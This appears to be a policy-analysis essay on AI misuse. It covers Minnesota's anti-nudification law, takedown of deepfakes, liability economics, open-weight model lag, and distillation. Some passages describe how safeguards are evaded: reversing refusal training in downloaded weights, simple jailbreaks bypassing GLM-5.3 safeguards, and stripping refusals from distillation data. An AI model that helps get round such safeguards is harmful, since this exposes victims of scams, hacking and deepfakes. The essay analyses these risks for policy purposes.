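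xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. It told the court that it would suspend features for Minnesota users to avoid fines, as MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports. On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after its passage to sue. He did not rule on whether xAI was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold during xAI's appeal, in one sentence without reasons. Neither ruling therefore says much about whether a state may ban such tools.

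Mike Masnick, who runs the technology site Techdirt, condemns both Grok and nudify apps but agrees with the free-speech objection because he considers the law far too broad. *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (Masnick, 2026) compares the new law with an older Minnesota law against distributing private sexual images, which the state's supreme court upheld in 2020 because it was narrow. The older law punished only people who distributed an image on purpose and without consent, and it exempted journalism, medicine, education and commercial art.

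The same limits are hard to write into a ban on a tool. A court can determine afterwards whether the person in the picture agreed, but a generator cannot verify consent, so a developer facing a $500,000 penalty per mistake will refuse artists and consenting models along with abusers. Lawmakers may accept these refusals, because few people have a pressing need for a realistic nude of someone identifiable. They could also reduce them by penalising companies that advertise undressing features or fail to take reasonable precautions, instead of penalising every picture that gets through.

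The Minnesota law is broad, but it may not cover the pictures that caused the outcry, because many of Grok's images on X showed women in bikinis with no intimate part exposed. The Take It Down Act has the same gap. Its definition requires nudity or sexual conduct, so platforms may leave many of those pictures online. X's own January rule against "revealing clothing" was stricter than either law.

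### What removal does for the person in the picture

Grok's refusals don't protect a woman if a colleague makes an intimate deepfake of her with an open-weight model on a home computer. Ding and colleagues report tens of thousands of variants of such models built for this purpose. The woman can still have the picture taken off the sites where her family, friends and employer are likely to see it. On the 4chan board, most targets seemed to be private individuals, whom posters often described as girlfriends, wives, co-workers or classmates. Such a target may be harmed more by a few dozen viewers who know her than by thousands of strangers, and removal even after several days can stop some people she knows from seeing the picture.

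Matching services make a removal last longer. With StopNCII, a person's own device hashes the picture, and only the hash goes to participating platforms, which include X. The FTC's chairman has asked platforms to hash the images they remove and consider sharing the hashes with StopNCII, according to *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The Act doesn't require this.

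Hash matching can help a blackmail victim before anything is public. If the blackmailer has sent her the picture as proof, she can submit its hash to a shared list, and participating platforms can block the first attempt to post it. The match fails if he alters the picture enough or generates another, and a forum that ignores removal requests is unlikely to check the list.

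## Harm that no later action can undo

Taking down an intimate deepfake after several days can still help, because the harm is continuing. The formulas for scams, phishing and viral posts are based on the same assumption, that harm accumulates until a defender steps in and stops it. The assumption fails in three situations.

A catastrophic event can be over before anyone responds. If someone releases a pathogen or a poison, closing their account the next day does not prevent the harm, and no payment can compensate the people it kills.

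Takedown does not remove knowledge that someone has already received. The group in northern Yemen lost its Claude accounts but kept simulation software that ran without Claude. A supplier or customs officer may still be able to stop the group from using it.

Defenders have fewer ways to respond when someone saves a copy of an open-weight model than when someone saves a single answer. The person with the model can keep asking it new questions for years, including why the last attempt failed, and no developer sees the requests.

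### Rules before, penalties after

Economists who study accidents have long compared acting before harm with acting after it. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compares safety rules, which require precautions, with liability, which makes whoever caused the harm pay for it. Liability also prevents some harm, since people who expect to pay are more careful. Four factors determine which works better.

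| Factor | Liability works better when | Safety rules work better when |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The people creating the risk understand it best | The authority understands it best |
| Ability to pay | Those responsible can pay for all the harm | The harm exceeds what they own |
| Chance of escaping suit | Victims can find and sue those responsible | Victims can't trace the cause |
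| Administrative cost | Harm is rare, so courts hear few cases | Checking in advance costs less than the lawsuits |

Shavell concludes that societies' actual choices between prevention and penalties after the fact have been broadly rational. For AI misuse, some factors favour penalties. A developer knows its model better than any government does, and only the user knows what an answer is for. Screening also has a high administrative cost, since it means checking millions of honest requests to catch a few bad ones. Other factors favour prevention. Many offenders are never sued, because a widower who has been scammed may not know who wrote to him, and the scammer may live abroad. Banning a scammer's account is also a much milder penalty than damages, because the scammer keeps the money and needs only a new account.

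Ability to pay matters most for rare disasters. Suppose that there is a probability $p$ of harm $H$, and that a precaution would remove the risk. Society gains from any precaution that costs less than $p \times H$. But someone who fears only liability will take it only if

$$\text{cost} < q \times p \times \min(H, A)$$

where $q$ is the chance that a court makes them pay and $A$ is everything they own. If a $100 billion loss has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, the precaution is worth up to $100 million to society. A developer that owns $20 billion and has an even chance of escaping suit has reason to spend at most $10 million on it. A user with $50,000 and the same chance would spend at most $25. Awarding larger damages would change neither figure, because nobody can pay more than they own. Economists, Shavell among them, call this the judgment-proof problem. Prison can deter people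 without assets, but that penalty has a ceiling too, and it means little to someone who is prepared to die or who works for a government that protects them.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows that combining safety rules with liability generally works better than using either alone. In the model, the regulator knows too little about each risk to set the right precautions, and liability is too weak because some offenders are never sued or can't pay.

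Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion by considering uncertainty. A company that can't predict how much care a court will demand may take too little or too much. A rule set in advance can correct this, and because liability still applies, the rule can be less strict than it would need to be alone. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) regard the 1990 argument as a conjecture and add a premise to complete it. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be to block only the most clearly dangerous requests and leave the rest to monitoring and bans. Without monitoring and bans, the filter would have to be stricter and would refuse many more honest users.

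### Two invented cases

In the first case, a developer already monitors its users and bans scammers. Each year, a thousand scams still succeed before the scammers are banned, costing victims $2,000 each, or $2 million in total. A block that stops 80 percent of these scams would save victims $1.6 million a year but cost $5 million, including the cost to honest users whose requests it refuses. The developer should therefore keep relying on monitoring and bans rather than add the block.

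In the second case, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that someone uses the model to cause a $100 billion loss. Bans come too late to prevent the loss. The expected loss is $100 million a year, so a block that halves the chance saves $50 million a year on average. If the block also costs $5 million, it saves ten times what it costs.

| | Scams | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly harm that reaction leaves | $2 million | $100 million |
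| Share of that harm the block prevents | 80% | 50% |
| Yearly saving | $1.6 million | $50 million |
| Yearly cost of the block | $5 million | $5 million |
| Net result | $3.4 million loss | $45 million gain |

The answers differ because of how much harm reaction leaves behind. The block is actually better at stopping scams than at stopping the catastrophe.

Both answers depend on guesses. The block would be worthwhile against scams if there were more than 3,125 a year, but a developer can count only the scams it finds. If it finds fewer than about a third of them, the true number is above 3,125. Undetected scammers also keep taking money, which lowers the number of scams needed to make the block worthwhile.

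The chance of a catastrophe is much harder to check. The block stops being worthwhile if the true chance is below one in 10,000 a year, which is hard to distinguish from one in a thousand by experience alone. The chance of going ten years without a disaster is 99 percent at the higher risk and 99.9 percent at the lower one. The assumption that prevention halves the risk may also be wrong. If most attackers could use another model, the block might reduce the risk by only 5 percent and just break even. But the calculation also treats a small chance of losing $100 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $100 million every year. Most people would pay extra to avoid the disaster, which strengthens the case for prevention.

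### Deleting a model that people have downloaded

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. The model keeps its refusal training, but anyone with the weights can often reverse it easily. AISI also lists benefits of open weights: people can run the model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own work and rely on it not to change, and some safety research requires access to the weights.

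A website that hosts a model can delete its own file but not the copies people have already downloaded. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted more than 34,000 image models made to depict particular people. They had been downloaded about 15 million times, or roughly 440 times each on average, though some people may have downloaded the same model more than once.

Most of the evidence concerns Civitai, a site for sharing image models. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, it banned models of real people and deleted at least 50,000. It gave uploaders a short warning, and users organised on the chat service Discord to save the models before the deletion. By July they had put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, another sharing site, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The uploaders used names such as "Test model" to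 hide what the files were for. A separate website lets people find the new copy of a deleted model by its name or hash.

Platforms normally use hashes to block material, but here the users used them to catalogue it. The new copies are probably identical to the old files. If so, Hugging Face could block them with the same hashes, at least until uploaders altered the files slightly.

Wang, Xu and Lin found the same problem on a larger scale in *Measuring the Ecosystem of Open-Source Text-to-Image Models* (2026). They identified 23,947 image models made for purposes that the main sharing sites prohibit or restrict. About 41 percent existed on more than one site, and 12 percent remained available after their original host had banned them. An index called CivArchive, which publishes no content policy, helps people find the copies. The 12 percent is not the share of banned models that survive,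 because the researchers couldn't count those that had disappeared. The total also includes models for ordinary pornography and copyright infringement, and only 935 of the models depicted real people.

*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) notes that Civitai's ban could not remove models already in circulation. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that some prohibited models stayed online after removals. Its search for terms associated with abuse found more than 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face, though terms such as "realistic" and "girl" must have matched many models unrelated to abuse.

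Deletion still makes abuse less convenient. The 5,000 models on Hugging Face were about a tenth of those Civitai deleted, and someone who used to browse Civitai now has to know where the archive is. Some users depend on a company to run the model for them. Wang and colleagues found two companies that offered 3,930 of the prohibited models as online services. Those companies can still ban a customer or stop offering a model, even though nobody can recall the files.

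### How long a closed developer's defences last

Blocking and bans on a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private, protect the public only until an open-weight model can do the same things. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this delay by taking an open-weight model's score on a set of tests and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached that score.

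On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears, so Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out in November. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

The lag in hacking ability is longer. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months in October. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart caution that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

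It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in hacking ability in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) supports the lower end of that range, since it matched a June model's hacking ability to that of a closed model from February. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag in general ability of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The groups use different tests, so their figures don't form a single trend.

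Blocking prevents much less harm when alternatives catch up quickly. In the earlier example, a safeguard prevented 76 units of harm because the best alternative was much weaker than the guarded model. Suppose the safeguard prevents 76 units a month at launch and the alternative catches up steadily over six months. The safeguard prevents an average of 38 units a month over that period, or 228 in total. If the alternative catches up in three months, the total is 114. Once the alternative has caught up, the safeguard prevents almost nothing but still inconveniences honest users. Bans also lose their value, because a banned offender can move to the open-weight model.

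Switching models doesn't necessarily cost the offender more, either. At advertised prices, one of AISI's simulated network attacks cost about $85 to run with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and about $46 with GLM-5.2, although GLM-5.2 didn't get as far into the network.

GLM-5.3 shows how restricting access to a capable model can stop working as a defence. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated hacking tools on its own from start to finish. Anthropic gave the model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which has similar skills. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated tests, simple techniques that failed against Claude models bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards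 64 to 100 percent of the time. The paper was written for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai.

Z.ai had planned to delay releasing the model's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai could change every copy of the model only before it released the weights.

### Abilities copied from a model's answers

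A developer can also lose control of an ability without publishing any weights. Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, changes the new model's parameters, so the company doing it no longer needs an account after training. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's answers to train three successive versions of Qwen. Banning Alibaba's two pools of accounts did not remove what those versions had already learned.

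Training a new model on an existing model's answers copies abilities without reproducing safeguards such as the classifiers that screen those answers. The answers may include refusals, but the company training the new model can delete them first. The new model then learns from thousands of tasks done well and few refusals.

Resellers save their customers' conversations with Claude, often without the customers' knowledge, and sell them to companies that train models. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime trained on transcripts it had bought this way. Closing the accounts used to produce the transcripts would not recover the copies already sold.

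A developer would have to detect distillation very quickly to limit what another company learns from its model. Anthropic attributes more than 400,000 requests over 20 days to Xiaomi. Alibaba's campaign peaked at almost 3 million requests a day, a rate that would reach 400,000 in a little over three hours. In Anthropic's research, distillation produced large gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

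Anthropic has therefore added prevention. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing all of it, which makes its answers less useful for training another model. Honest users can no longer check the full reasoning either. Outsiders can't tell how much of the Chinese models' ability came from Claude. But if a company copies an ability and publishes its model's weights, as Z.ai and Moonshot do with theirs, the ability becomes available to everyone.

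### Defending the targets instead

Some people conclude that society should put less effort into restricting models and more into protecting what attackers might target. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) responds to a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Uren infers that the agencies no longer think it possible to keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users.

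Software is the strongest example for this view. Once a flaw is repaired, attackers can't exploit it, whichever model they use, and one update can protect everyone who installs it. Email scanners and bank controls on suspicious transfers also work whether or not the criminal used AI.

Many critical vulnerabilities became public in October 2026, a month some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) thinks that more people and resources are now going into fixing software. He takes reports of overworked emergency teams as a sign that the system is working, but he expects the number of vulnerabilities to keep rising for a long time.

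Security fixes can also help attackers. When Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes a fix, anyone can study it to find the flaw before users receive the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 do this for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. A victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files and steal saved passwords. Mozilla could reduce the danger by shipping fixes sooner after publishing them, but this would help less in the many hospitals and factories that install updates late.

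Restricting models also gives defenders time to improve their defences. Anthropic's trusted defenders had a head start because the company withheld Mythos Preview from everyone else. Suppose defenders need eight months to repair their software and an equally capable open-weight model appears after six. Attackers then have two months to use it against unrepaired systems, whereas they would have had eight if the closed model had been available to everyone from the start. Uren's argument is a good reason to expect restrictions to be temporary, but they can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time.

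Adaptation is much slower outside software. Scientists need months to develop, test and distribute a vaccine, and a new pathogen can spread in the meantime. Intimate deepfakes may have no comparable remedy. A woman can ask websites to remove an AI model of her face, but she can't disable the copies people have already made.
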